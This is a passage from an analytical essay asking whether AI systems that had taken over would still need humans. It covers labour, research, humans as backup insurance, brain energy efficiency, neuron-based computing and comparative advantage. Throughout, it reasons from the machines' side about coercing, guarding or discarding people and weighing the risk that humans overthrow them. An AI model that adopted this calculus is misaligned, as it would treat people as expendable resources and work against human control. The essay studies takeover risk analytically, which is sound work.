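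In the debate, tacit knowledge is the strongest argument for keeping people for what they know. But it would protect a technician only until the machines had learned what she knows. After a takeover, they could film her at work, question her and have robots practise beside her, though she would have a strong reason to teach them slowly.

### Hands or thinking

Cotra asked Lee about a weaker milestone, in which machines would need people only for unskilled physical work. The workers would wear cameras on their heads, and an AI would tell them what to do through earpieces. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

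Cotra and Lee disagree about how many human workers would be needed. Cotra imagines millions of robots doing most of the work, with only thousands of people handling the awkward tasks. Lee says it would take tens of millions of people, though he later admits he doesn't know whether the figure is millions or hundreds of millions. He thinks the number is large because the awkward tasks are scattered. Somebody has to climb telephone poles and crawl under floors to connect cables, and if a mine in Chile needs a person for the last 1% of the work, that person has to be in Chile.

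Cotra guesses that today's AIs also need tens of millions of people. But even 80 million is only about 1% of the world's population. Those workers would need other people to grow their food and treat their illnesses, unless machines did that, so the total could be several times higher. Even so, machines that couldn't survive human extinction might still survive the deaths of most people.

The earpiece example is also weak support for keeping human brains as cognitive resources, because the worker contributes only manual labour. The AI knows what the job is, why it matters and what to do next.

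The line between needing people's bodies and needing their brains is a little less clear if Cotra is right that robots mainly lack good brains. A worker picking up a cable in a dark crawl space relies on her brain for perception, balance and fine control of her fingers. If robot bodies were good enough and only this control were missing, the machines might have people steer robots from a distance. They would then need people for modest mental work rather than for their hands. Still, robotics companies are trying to automate robot control, and nobody in the debate suggests that brains have a lasting advantage at it.

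### What AI research still needed from people in late 2026

AIs would more plausibly depend on human thought for research. They would need new science and technology to keep growing, and if they still needed people to produce these, they would have a reason to keep scientists.

In a later Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra describes three stages in automating an industry. *Adequacy* comes when machines can produce something, however slowly, with no people at all. Farming hasn't reached it, because even the best tractors would sit idle without people. *Parity* comes when removing the machines would slow the work more than removing the people would. *Supremacy* comes when removing the people would speed up the work, so they are no longer worth feeding and managing.

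Machines need people only until adequacy. From then until supremacy, they could manage alone but would get more done with human help, so keeping people would make sense only if that help outweighed their upkeep and the risk they posed. When she wrote the post, Cotra didn't think AI research had reached adequacy, and she expected it would stop within weeks if only AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) were left to do it. She wasn't certain, and expected adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year.

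In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

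This figure covers only successful tasks, and OpenAI used an AI system to judge which tasks had succeeded. It also doesn't measure how much the help mattered. Some interventions may have rescued an attempt that would have failed, while others may have saved a few minutes. OpenAI's description of the division of labour is more useful. Agents wrote code, monitored experiments and solved technical problems, but did very little high-level planning. People still set priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to expand, pause or release a system. The company hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and need less supervision.

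According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rates AI's role in its own research on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August 2026, 26% of the company's AI research and development was at AL4, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

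Supervising AI agents takes a lot of time. *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a study that Anthropic published in October. By August, agents directed by Anthropic's staff were running for six times as many hours as the staff themselves. In some teams, reading all of the agents' output could have taken more than half the working week, and employees said that checking and coordination were becoming serious limits.

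All these figures come from the companies themselves. The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main estimate, that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current speedup. It adds that the 1.9 estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included.

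METR nevertheless found that people still controlled the research and used AI mainly as an assistant. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes METR's conclusion that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. However, Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", and METR found no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would take effect within a year. Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Most of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, where human judgement should matter least.

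AI research still needed people in late 2026, mostly to choose what to do and decide whether it had worked. The remaining human work could become more valuable for a while. Suppose people must do a tenth of the work at their usual speed and machines do the rest instantly. Research would then go ten times as fast, and the machines would spend all of that time waiting for people. An AI in that position would take good care of the few scientists it still needed until it could do their share of the work itself.

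The figures are still an uncertain guide to what machines would need after a takeover. People choose OpenAI's priorities partly because it is their company, and they check agents' work partly to keep the agents under control. Machines that had taken over would not need people for either reason. An AI able to take over would probably also be a better researcher than the models of 2026. If it still needed human scientists, it might not need many. Cotra puts the number of people working on advancing AI today in the thousands.

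### People as insurance

Others have suggested that machines would keep people permanently, in case something went wrong. One person who answered Sotala's 2012 request for examples had interviewed Vernor Vinge, the science fiction writer who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, a point at which machine intelligence advances beyond human understanding. According to the interviewer, Vinge gave two reasons why machines would keep people. The first was that life is like a computer program whose parts all call on one another, so removing every dependency is very hard. The second was that people are a kind of backup, because if all the machines disappeared, people would by nature build their way up to a singularity again.

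The source for both ideas is a two-sentence paraphrase of a conversation, but they are worth taking seriously. Cotra expects a period in which nobody is sure whether AI is self-sufficient, because people are still doing odd jobs throughout the system and it isn't clear which jobs matter. Machines could be equally unsure. If they kept people too long, they would waste some food and run some risk, but if they killed everyone too early, they could not undo it.

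The machines could reduce this uncertainty by experiment. They might withdraw all human workers from one industry or region for a few years, see what broke, and send the workers back if necessary. After enough trials, they would have found most of the ways they still depended on people. The rest would matter only in rare emergencies, and a cautious machine might keep some people for a very long time in case one occurred.

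In an essay cross-posted to the Effective Altruism Forum, A. Nobody imagines an AI keeping people as caretakers in case a severe solar flare, an electromagnetic pulse or a system-wide malfunction disables the machines and their robots. People might still be able to improvise repairs. The AI would keep as few of them as it could and make them comfortable, so that they would want it to keep working. A. Nobody considers this unlikely, and concedes that the AI could almost certainly design something to do the same job and that people would at best be an extra layer of protection.

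We can work out roughly what this extra layer is worth. Over some long period, let p be the chance of a disaster that disables the machines but leaves the people alive. Let s be the chance that other backups then restore the machines, and q the chance that people succeed if those backups fail. If L is everything the machines would lose, the insurance is worth p(1 − s)qL. The people also have some chance, r, of bringing the machines down themselves. With U as upkeep, keeping them pays only if

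p(1 − s)qL > U + rL

For machines with their whole future at stake, L would be so large that upkeep hardly mattered. The condition would then be close to

p(1 − s)q > r

Keeping people as a backup makes the machines safer only if people are more likely to rescue the machines than to overthrow them. As an invented example, suppose that the chance of a disaster in which the machines need rescuing is 1% over some period, other backups work 90% of the time, and people succeed in half of the remaining cases. The chance that people save the machines is then 0.05%, or one in 2,000. If people are more likely than that to overthrow the machines over the same period, keeping them makes the machines less safe. Reliable backups of other kinds therefore reduce the value of a human one, however much the machines have to lose.

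A further problem with Vinge's second reason is that people who rebuilt AI from scratch would build a different AI, probably with different goals. They might also be more careful the second time. People would be a backup for machines in general, but the machines in charge would want to preserve their own goals. To do that, they would have to leave copies of themselves and hope that people chose to restart them.

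### What kind of reserve would work

The number of people needed depends on the job. A small crew could reconnect a power supply and switch on a stored computer, but rebuilding the industry that makes computers is much harder. If Lee is right that humanity might need decades to restart chip factories with all the machines and manuals intact, a few thousand caretakers would have little hope of doing it from ruins, especially as they would have to spend most of their time growing food. A reserve on Vinge's plan might therefore need millions of people with a wide range of skills, which is close to keeping a civilisation. The machines would prefer a small crew if that were enough, but a small crew is also the easiest to replace with robots.

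At least some people in a reserve would have to be awake, because nobody can freeze an adult and revive them later. Frozen embryos can last for decades, but after a disaster somebody would still have to carry them to term, raise the children and teach them engineering. A living population avoids this problem and can repair and reproduce itself without a factory. But it also changes over time, and after a thousand years without a disaster the caretakers might have forgotten what the equipment was for, or started worshipping it.

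The caretakers would also need some freedom. A. Nobody's essay calls for caretakers who depend on the AI for comfort and essential resources, and who have been raised so that they can't imagine living without it. This might make them loyal, but it would also make them poor caretakers. If the AI supplied their food, the disaster that stopped the AI would starve them. The essay itself warns that too much control could leave people unable to solve new problems, and solving new problems is the only reason to keep them. People who could rebuild the machines would have to know how they worked, have tools and be used to making their own decisions. This would also make them better saboteurs, so q and r would tend to rise together.

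Serving as a backup is one of the few jobs for which being biological could itself be an advantage. An emulation of an engineer might think as well as the engineer, but it would run on the same kind of hardware as the other machines and could fail along with them. A person can survive an electrical event that ruins a computer, but so can a computer that is switched off, disconnected and stored deep underground. The machines could store several such computers in distant places, including other planets, with simple robots to switch them on if the main system stopped responding. Stored equipment decays, but the machines could inspect and replace it while the main system still worked.

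Storing copies of themselves far away wouldn't protect the machines from a blind spot that all the copies shared, the same kind of flaw that might justify keeping a panel of human advisers. Such a flaw could disable the copies as soon as they were started, and this is the best argument for keeping people as a backup. The machines could store older versions or build a few systems on quite different principles, but the flaw could affect those choices too, and they couldn't completely rule that out by thinking harder.

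### What happens as each need ends

If research stops needing people before mining and construction do, as Cotra expects, the machines would lose their main reason to keep human thinkers while they still needed manual labour. A physicist would then be no more useful to them than any other manual worker, and perhaps less. Millions of people might live through this period, but very few would be kept for their thinking. If robots improved faster than the machines' research judgement, the machines might instead keep a few thousand scientists and have no use for miners.

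The number of people needed would fall as robots took over more of the work. Cotra notes that once only thousands or hundreds are needed, a few coerced or willing people could be enough to support a takeover. People would also lose bargaining power. Tens of millions of workers in every country could do enormous damage by stopping work together, but the machines could guard a thousand workers and train robots to replace them. Technicians with rare knowledge might keep their bargaining power longer, but they would become easier to replace as they taught the robots what they knew.

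A reserve of people could outlast all of this, since it doesn't require people to be better than machines at anything in ordinary times. It would become less useful as the machines spread out. Each independent outpost would raise s, the chance that something other than people could restore the system, and lower p, because a single disaster would be less likely to reach every outpost. If machines had settled several planets and a solar flare wrecked the Earth's power grid, the damage would be local and they could repair it.

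## Brain tissue as computing hardware

Brains might still be useful as hardware to machines that had learned everything people know. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while a single chip in a modern AI data centre can draw 1,000. If it took many such chips to match one brain, the machines could save a lot of electricity by keeping brains, even if people thought no better than the machines did.

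### The physical limits of computing

Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* (2022) argues in detail that engineers will struggle to build anything more efficient than a brain. Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, was interested in how suddenly AI might improve, but his argument also bears on whether advanced AI would keep human brains.

He starts from the Landauer limit, the least heat that a computer must release when it erases one bit of information. The limit is

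E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature, this comes to about 0.02 electronvolts, a tiny unit of energy. Cannell argues that no useful computer can run this close to the limit, because a switch with so little energy would be wrong almost half the time. He thinks a reliable switch needs about 1 electronvolt.

He then treats a wire as a row of these switches, each about a nanometre long, so sending a bit farther takes more energy. At about 10 bits per second, all the wiring in a brain would need roughly 1 watt, or a tenth of that if it could tolerate more errors. Cannell compares each signal processed at a synapse to a multiplication with about 8-bit precision, which takes around 100,000 charged particles because each particle is so noisy. For the whole brain, that adds between 0.1 and 1 watt. He puts the brain's actual power at 10 watts and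 concludes that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the limit for its size.

Cannell estimates that in 2021 a graphics processing unit (GPU), the main kind of chip used for AI, could do about as many operations per second as a brain, but used about 300 watts. It had less than a thousandth of the memory needed to hold a brain-sized network. Around 1,000 GPUs together could hold one such network and run about 1,000 copies of it at once. He estimates that each copy would need about a kilowatt or less.

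*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply from 2023, disputes most of these steps. A computer can put a lot of energy into storing a bit reliably and recover most of it when it erases the bit, so reliability doesn't have to raise the minimum energy use. Designers can also multiply digitally instead of with noisy analogue signals. A digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers could in principle use less than 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 by Cannell's method. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

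In the comments on the reply, Cannell answered that ordinary computers do lose all this energy, as brains do, and that computers able to recover it may never be practical at room temperature. He agreed that he should speak of "limits for conventional computation". This concession matters little for what an AI could do overnight on existing chips, but it matters more for what machines would do after a takeover, since they could spend centuries developing superconducting wires or other unusual hardware.

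Cannell expects brains to lose their advantage even without such hardware. He thinks engineers will eventually run a brain-sized AI on about 10 watts by building chips that store and process information in the same place, as synapses do. If he is right, the brain's efficiency would give AIs a reason to copy its design, but only a temporary reason to keep human brains.

### Stiefel and Coggan's energy limit

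Two neuroscientists have claimed that energy rules out superintelligence altogether on present kinds of hardware. Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, estimate the power it would need as

E = E(brain) × f × G × s

where E(brain) is the power of one human brain, which they put at 12 watts. The factor f is how much more energy a computer needs than a brain for the same work. G is the number of people whose combined intelligence the AI must match, and s is how far it must exceed them. They set G at 8 billion and s at 3, because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's. With f at 2.7 × 10¹³, the result is 7.78 × 10²⁴ watts, or about 2% of the Sun's entire output. An AI that had to outdo only one person would still need about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States.

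Almost all of this depends on f, which comes from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate brain tissue in great biological detail. Simulating 10 million neurons took 270 kilowatts, and the computer needed more than eight hours to simulate one second. Stiefel and Coggan scale this power up to a human brain and get 2.7 gigawatts. They say this makes the brain 9 × 10⁸ times more efficient, but dividing by the brain's 12 watts gives about 2.3 × 10⁸. They then multiply by 30,000 to account for the simulation's slow speed. Correcting the division would cut the final figure to about a quarter, still far more power than anyone could supply.

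The larger problem is that f measures the energy needed to simulate a brain's biology, which may have little to do with the energy needed to think. Simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator, for example, takes far more energy than adding two numbers. Stiefel and Coggan anticipate this objection, accepting that a machine needn't copy every biological detail and that leaving some out might reduce the energy needed by a factor of 1,000. But they insist that the machine would have to do the same amount of computation as a brain, and they exclude "shortcuts" through clever programming. Their conclusion therefore rests largely on this assumption about computation.

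AI systems have since made the assumption much harder to defend. By the equation, matching a single brain would take 3.2 × 10¹⁴ watts, about 270 times American generating capacity. Yet OpenAI's "automated research intern" runs on hardware in ordinary data centres. In 2025, Google reported that a median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, about as much energy as a person's body uses in nine seconds. Stiefel and Coggan don't count success in limited domains as human-level intelligence, and no system in 2026 had every human ability. But each new ability that machines gain on a modest power supply is evidence against Stiefel and Coggan's value for f.

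Better chips explain only a little of this factor of 2.7 × 10¹³. Frontier, the supercomputer that Stiefel and Coggan cite, performs about 8 × 10¹⁰ operations per joule. By Nvidia's published figures, a rack of its Blackwell chips, which AI companies were installing in 2025, performs about 1.5 × 10¹². That is nearly 20 times as many, partly because AI can use less precise numbers. The AI systems needed so much less energy mainly because they did not simulate neurons.

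If Stiefel and Coggan were right, any superintelligent substitute for human brains would need an impossibly large amount of energy. That would be a strong reason to keep people, but it would also make takeover by a superintelligence very unlikely, as they point out. They suggest that machines built on biological principles, perhaps from large organic molecules, might get around the limit. An AI that could build such machines wouldn't need to keep people to get the same efficiency.

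### What 20 watts leaves out

*The Natural Science Underlying Big History* puts the brain's energy use at about 400 kilocalories a day, or 20 watts, which is 20–25% of the body's total. Because a brain can't run without a body, keeping one working takes 80 to 100 watts, not counting housing, medicine or guards.

Removing the body would save most of the food, but something would have to take over the body's work. According to *The uniqueness of the human brain*, the brain receives 16% of the blood the heart pumps. When the heart stops, a person loses consciousness within about 15 seconds, and neurons in several regions die after four to seven minutes. An isolated brain would need equipment to supply oxygen and glucose, remove waste, control temperature and prevent infection continuously for decades, and nobody knows how much power that equipment would use.

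People also need time to become useful. Someone who works from age 20 to 60 must first be fed for 20 years, which adds almost half to the food needed for each year of work. With sleep and time off, a person working 40 hours a week works less than a quarter of the time, so each hour of work takes the food energy of about four hours of living. The machines could demand longer hours, but tired people are much less useful for difficult mental work such as mathematics.

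The brain is slow, too. Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, and their signals travel at up to 100 metres per second. Cannell notes that both figures are about a million times lower than for a computer. Thought isn't a million times slower, because billions of neurons work at once, and people can recognise a picture in a few dozen steps. But machines with an urgent problem can often run software ten times as fast by using faster chips or dividing the work among more of them, while supplying a person with ten times the power wouldn't make them think ten times as fast.

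Finally, nobody can copy a trained brain unless emulation works, so the machines would have to feed and educate another child to get a second human expert. They could copy a trained AI model onto another computer in minutes, so they would need to train it only once.

### Food or electricity

To compare a person with a machine fairly, we have to trace both back to the same resource. Suppose that the machines can use a patch of sunlight either to grow food for one person or to generate electricity. The electricity they give up by growing food is

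electricity = food energy × (panel efficiency ÷ crop efficiency)

This calculation uses 100 watts for food energy, the upper end of the range above. Robert Blankenship and colleagues report in *Comparing Photosynthetic and Photovoltaic Efficiencies* (2011) that most crops store no more than about 1% of a year's sunlight. Agronomists find that grain makes up around half the above-ground dry weight of a modern cereal plant, so 0.5% is a reasonable estimate for the share of sunlight stored as food. Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Solar Energy Systems reports efficiencies above 20% for commercial silicon solar panels.

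If crops convert 0.5% of sunlight into food energy, growing the 100 watts of food a person needs takes 20,000 watts of sunlight. Solar panels with 20% efficiency would turn the same sunlight into 4,000 watts of electricity. A machine therefore breaks even on sunlight if it can match the person using 4,000 watts, rather than the 20 watts a brain uses.

The crop figure matters most. US maize yields about 11 tonnes per hectare, according to the US Department of Agriculture, which captures only about 0.3% of the energy in a year's sunlight. The world average for wheat, about 3.5 tonnes according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, captures closer to 0.1%. But the machines might not use crops. In 2022, Elizabeth Hann and colleagues made acetate from carbon dioxide, water and electricity, and fed it to algae, yeast and mushrooms. They estimated that, with solar panels, this method could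 turn sunlight into food about four times as efficiently as photosynthesis, which would raise the efficiency from 0.5% to 2%.

Machines also need energy beyond what their chips use. The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory assumes that large batteries return 85% of the electricity put into them, so sending two-thirds of the supply through batteries loses about 10%. Fraunhofer estimates that a solar panel takes about a year to generate the energy used to make it, or 4% of a 25-year life. The table below includes a further 25% for making the batteries and chips, and for buildings and cooling, but this figure is a guess.

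| Sunlight turned into food | Electricity given up to feed one person | After storage and manufacturing | The same, for a 20-watt isolated brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (average wheat) | 20,000 W | 13,000 W | 2,600 W |
| 0.3% (American maize) | 6,700 W | 4,300 W | 860 W |
| 0.5% | 4,000 W | 2,600 W | 520 W |
| 1% | 2,000 W | 1,300 W | 260 W |
| 2% (synthetic food) | 1,000 W | 650 W | 130 W |

The table understates the energy a person needs, because it counts only sunlight for the person but includes manufacturing for the machine. Supplying food also takes energy for fertiliser, tractors, processing, transport and cooking. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that food accounted for nearly 16% of the country's energy use in 2007, which comes to more than 1.5 kilowatts per person. The table also omits the energy needed for the isolated brain's life support.

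Cannell estimates that each brain-sized AI would need about a kilowatt on 2021 hardware. That is less than a person fed on any of the crops in the table would need, but more than a person fed on synthetic food or most of the isolated brains would. However, the research institute Epoch AI has estimated that leading AI chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year. At that rate, the kilowatt would fall to under 200 watts by 2026, and only an isolated brain fed on synthetic food would need less.

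Nobody is sure how much computing it takes to match a brain. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith judged that 10¹⁵ operations per second is more likely than not to be enough, though he thought the answer could plausibly be a hundred times higher or lower. Two Blackwell chips perform about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and draw about 3.3 kilowatts, including their share of the rack's power. At the top of Carlsmith's range, 10¹⁷ operations per second, matching a brain with these chips would take about 70 kilowatts, far more than the person would use.

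For work that AI can already do, the energy comparison doesn't depend on guesses about the brain. At Google's figure for energy per prompt, 4 kilowatts would answer more than 16,000 typical Gemini prompts an hour. Harder work takes more energy per answer, but even at a thousand times as much, the same power would produce about 16 answers an hour. For work that AI can't do, extra electricity may not help. People would then be worth keeping for their abilities, and their low power use would be a minor benefit.

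Including the energy used for training doesn't reverse the comparison either. Meta's published figures for Llama 3.1, its largest 2024 language model, imply that the chips used about 22 gigawatt-hours in training. Solar panels could make about 0.7 gigawatt-hours from the sunlight needed to grow one child's food up to age 20, assuming the child uses 100 watts throughout and applying the 0.5% crop figure. So training the model used about as much energy as feeding 30 children. Llama 3.1 can't do everything a 20-year-old can, and newer models may need far more training. But if a model did match an expert, the machines could run a million copies without training it again.

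### Neurons that play Pong

So far, the best case for biological hardware involves brain tissue without a body. Researchers have begun to build computers from cultured neurons, though these do far simpler work than a brain.

Researchers grow the cells on a grid of tiny electrodes called a microelectrode array. When a neuron fires, it slightly changes the voltage in the fluid around it, and a nearby electrode detects the change. To send information in, the computer applies small electrical pulses that make neurons near an electrode fire. It can encode a number by choosing which electrode to use, how often to pulse it, or both.

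The best-known experiment is DishBrain, which Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) describe in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*. Kagan, Kitchen and several of their co-authors worked at Cortical Labs, an Australian company that now sells computers containing neurons. The team grew cells from mouse embryos or human stem cells on an array and connected it to a version of the video game *Pong*. Each array held about a million cells, according to *Playing Brains*, an article on the ethics of the experiment.

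Eight electrodes signaled the ball's position to the culture with pulses at 4 to 40 a second. Software moved the paddle up or down depending on which of two other areas was more active. When the paddle hit the ball, all the electrodes gave the same brief, regular burst. When it missed, the culture received four seconds of random pulses. The researchers chose this feedback because of the *free energy principle*, a theory that living systems act to make what they sense more predictable. If the theory is right, neurons should learn to hit the ball to avoid the random pulses.

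The main experiment had 399 sessions. As controls, the researchers used dishes without cells, cultures that moved the paddle but received no signals about the ball's position, and software that moved the paddle at random. Only the cultures that received the game signals made longer rallies in the last 15 minutes than in the first five. In those last 15 minutes, their average rally was also longer than that of every control.

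But the cultures were not good at *Pong*. The researchers counted anything over three hits in a row as a long rally. The human cultures began worse than the dishes without cells, so part of their improvement was recovery from a bad start. The mouse cultures missed the first ball about as often as the dishes without cells.

A further experiment, with 486 sessions over three days, tested the effect of the feedback. Cultures improved during a session if they got regular pulses after a hit and random ones after a miss. They did not improve significantly if the researchers replaced the feedback with silence or let the ball bounce on after a miss. This is good evidence that feedback changed what the neurons did. However, performance didn't keep rising from one day to the next, and a computer that had to be retrained every day would be of limited use.

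*Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* compares the cultures with software that learns through trial and error. The cultures did better when both had only as much practice as the cultures could get in a real session. Learning from little practice could be valuable where each attempt is slow or expensive. But software can play millions of simulated games, and by 2015 a Google DeepMind program had used extensive simulated practice to beat a professional games tester at Atari's *Pong*.

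### Organoids and biological data centres

In 2023, Hongwei Cai and colleagues, most of them at Indiana University, reported on Brainoware, a system that used a human brain organoid, which has more varied cells and connections than a flat culture. They used reservoir computing, in which a complicated system, here the organoid, transforms an input and simple software learns to interpret the result. Similarly, someone who had watched enough ripples in a pond could learn to tell what kind of stone had been dropped in.

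The researchers turned 240 recordings of eight men speaking Japanese vowels into patterns of electrical pulses, and the software tried to identify the speaker from the organoid's response. Accuracy rose from about 51% to 78% over two days of training. A drug that blocks changes at synapses prevented the improvement, which suggests that the organoid itself had changed. Brainoware also learned to predict a simple chaotic equation. On that task, it did slightly worse than an artificial network with a form of short-term memory but needed less than a tenth as much training.

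These results are interesting as biology, but 78% is a poor score for speaker recognition. Ordinary software identifies speakers in a very similar set of recordings more than 95% of the time and doesn't require an incubator. Cai and colleagues also relied on conventional computers, which use power too, to prepare the signals and interpret the output.

FinalSpark, a Swiss company, rents researchers online access to living organoids. In a 2024 paper, its founder Fred Jordan and colleagues described a system of 16 organoids, each with about 10,000 neurons and eight electrodes. Early organoids lasted only hours on the electrodes, but the best later ones survived for about 100 days. The company says neurons could use perhaps a million times less energy than digital processors. Jordan and colleagues showed that scientists can stimulate and record organoids remotely around the clock, but not that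 organoids can do useful computation with less energy than a chip.

Cortical Labs has built the largest systems. Its CL1 costs $35,000, according to TechSpot's *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom* (2026). Each unit contains about 200,000 human neurons and can keep them alive for up to six months, as TechSpot's *That Doom-running, human brain cell-powered computer is headed for data centers* reports. The neurons played a simplified version of *Doom*, a shooting game much harder than *Pong*. Antena 3's *Un startup construiește primul „centru biologic de date” din lume*, a Romanian news report, describes the set-ups as very restricted and compares the neurons' role to reservoir computing. It is therefore important to test how well the surrounding software could play the game if the neurons were switched off or replaced by random signals.

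In August 2026, Cortical Labs and its partners presented a rack of 20 units at the National University of Singapore. A site in Melbourne has 120 units. IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) gives the Singapore rack 16 million neurons, but 20 units with 200,000 neurons each would have 4 million. The 16 million figure would require 800,000 neurons per unit, which is the number TechSpot gives for the older *Pong* experiment.

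The partners promote the rack as a way to save electricity. *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating* (Stan, 2026) reports that each unit draws about 25 watts and a full rack 800 to 1,000 watts, while a rack of AI chips can draw over 100 kilowatts. This compares only power draw, not the amount of computing each rack does. In October, Nexithon Technologies' *The Biological Data Center* (2026) reported that no benchmark supporting the energy claim had yet been published.

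Cortical Labs' chief executive has also said that the system uses less energy than a handheld calculator, which seems inconsistent with 25 watts unless he meant only the cells. Figures in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* imply that 200,000 neurons in the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, use about 0.15 milliwatts. If cultured neurons use a similar amount, more than 99.99% of a CL1's power goes to the equipment around them.

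A human brain supports about 5 billion neurons per watt, based on the 80 billion neurons and 15 watts in *Physical principles for scalable neural recording*. A CL1 supports 8,000 per watt. Matching the brain's number of neurons would take 400,000 units, which would draw 10 megawatts and cost $14 billion at the current price. The company would have to replace most of the cells twice a year. Larger systems could share pumps and electronics, which should reduce the power and cost per neuron. But by late 2026, nobody had shown a useful task that cultured neurons did better or more cheaply than ordinary computers.

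### Keeping people or growing tissue

If cultured neurons did become useful, the machines could grow them without keeping any people. The human neurons in DishBrain came from induced pluripotent stem cells, which scientists make by reprogramming adult cells. These stem cells can keep dividing in a dish, and laboratories can freeze them for years. A few freezers of them could therefore supply as many neurons as the machines had equipment to grow. The neurons might not even have to be human, since mouse neurons learned *Pong* nearly as well.

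Engineered tissue shares the low energy use that makes human brains attractive as hardware, since a living neuron uses little energy whether it is in a person or in a tank. Better evidence for biological computing therefore also raises the value of engineered tissue as a substitute for human brains. Machines could redesign the tissue, and might grow brains too large to fit in a skull, cool them with chilled fluid and connect them directly to computers. Tissue would also be easier to control than people.

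People would still have an advantage in how their brains are organised. A person's brain develops through a long sequence of biological steps and then learns from a body, a language and other people, while a dish of neurons has done neither. If the machines needed a mathematician's brain, 80 billion loose neurons would be no substitute, and growing and educating a complete brain could take as long as raising a child. The machines might then keep existing people while they learned how to do it faster. But they would be keeping people for their development and education, which the machines might also learn to reproduce in software.

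### Possible sentience

Engineered tissue might have experiences of its own. Kagan and colleagues called their cultures sentient, but they defined the word as "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes, which is broad enough that it might include a thermostat that learns a household's routine. In ethics, sentience usually means the capacity to have feelings, such as pain or pleasure, and learning *Pong* is poor evidence of that. In 2023, Fuat Balcı and 29 other scientists published a reply in the same journal, arguing that the experiment didn't justify claims of sentience or intelligence.

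The number of neurons alone doesn't show whether a culture can suffer. A CL1 contains more neurons than a fruit fly's brain, and some researchers take seriously the possibility that insects feel pain. But a fly's neurons form specialised circuits that respond to injury, control a body and direct attention. Neurons in a flat culture aren't organised into such circuits, and they have no pain receptors. It would be surprising if they suffered, although nobody has a test that could rule it out.

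Organoids are more worrying because they develop some of the brain's structure. In 2019, Cleber Trujillo and colleagues found that cortical organoids several months old produced electrical rhythms that shared some features with those of premature babies, though this doesn't prove that they have similar experiences. The philosopher Jonathan Birch suggests in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024) that we should treat an organoid as possibly sentient if it has a working brainstem that regulates arousal and produces cycles of sleep and waking. On some theories, the brainstem is enough for basic feelings.

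Advanced AI might have reasons to grow tissue that meets Birch's condition. Better organised tissue would probably perform better, and a brain that could sleep and wake might learn more, but such a brain would also be more likely to feel something. DishBrain learned when its mistakes were followed by four seconds of unpredictable electrical stimulation, and nobody knows what a more developed brain would experience under the same training. AI systems that cared only about the brain's output would use whatever feedback worked best, regardless of how it felt to the brain.

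## Comparative advantage and the cost of keeping people

Machines that did every mental task better than people, and on less power, might still gain from human work. In 1817, the economist David Ricardo explained how a country that is better at making everything can still gain by trading with one that is worse. The gain depends on *comparative advantage*. A party has a comparative advantage at a task if it gives up the least other output to do it, even if it is worse at every task. Almost everyone has a comparative advantage at something, so some people expect humans to have work however good AI becomes.

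### A worked example

Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 proofs or describe 100 pictures, while a person can write 1 proof or describe 10 pictures. The machine is better at both. But it gives up one proof for each picture it describes, while the person gives up only a tenth of a proof, so the person has a comparative advantage in describing pictures.

Now suppose that there are ten machines, and that they need 100 descriptions an hour and as many proofs as possible.

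| Arrangement | Descriptions per hour | Proofs per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Ten machines alone | 100 | 900 |
| Ten machines, and a person writing proofs | 100 | 901 |
| Ten machines, and a person describing pictures | 100 | 910 |
| The person's upkeep turned into a fifth of a machine | 100 | 920 |

If nobody can build more machines, the person is worth having. When she describes ten pictures, she frees a tenth of a machine's time, which is enough to write ten more proofs.

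The last row drops the limit on machines. Suppose the land, energy and materials that keep the person alive could instead build and run a fifth of a machine, which can describe 20 pictures or write 20 proofs an hour. Replacing the person then gains ten proofs an hour. She still has a comparative advantage at describing pictures, but the resources that keep her alive would produce more if they were used for machines.

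In general, let b be the fraction of a machine's work that a person can do at her best task, and k the fraction of a machine that her upkeep could supply. Leaving aside the risk she poses, the machines gain by keeping her only if

b > k

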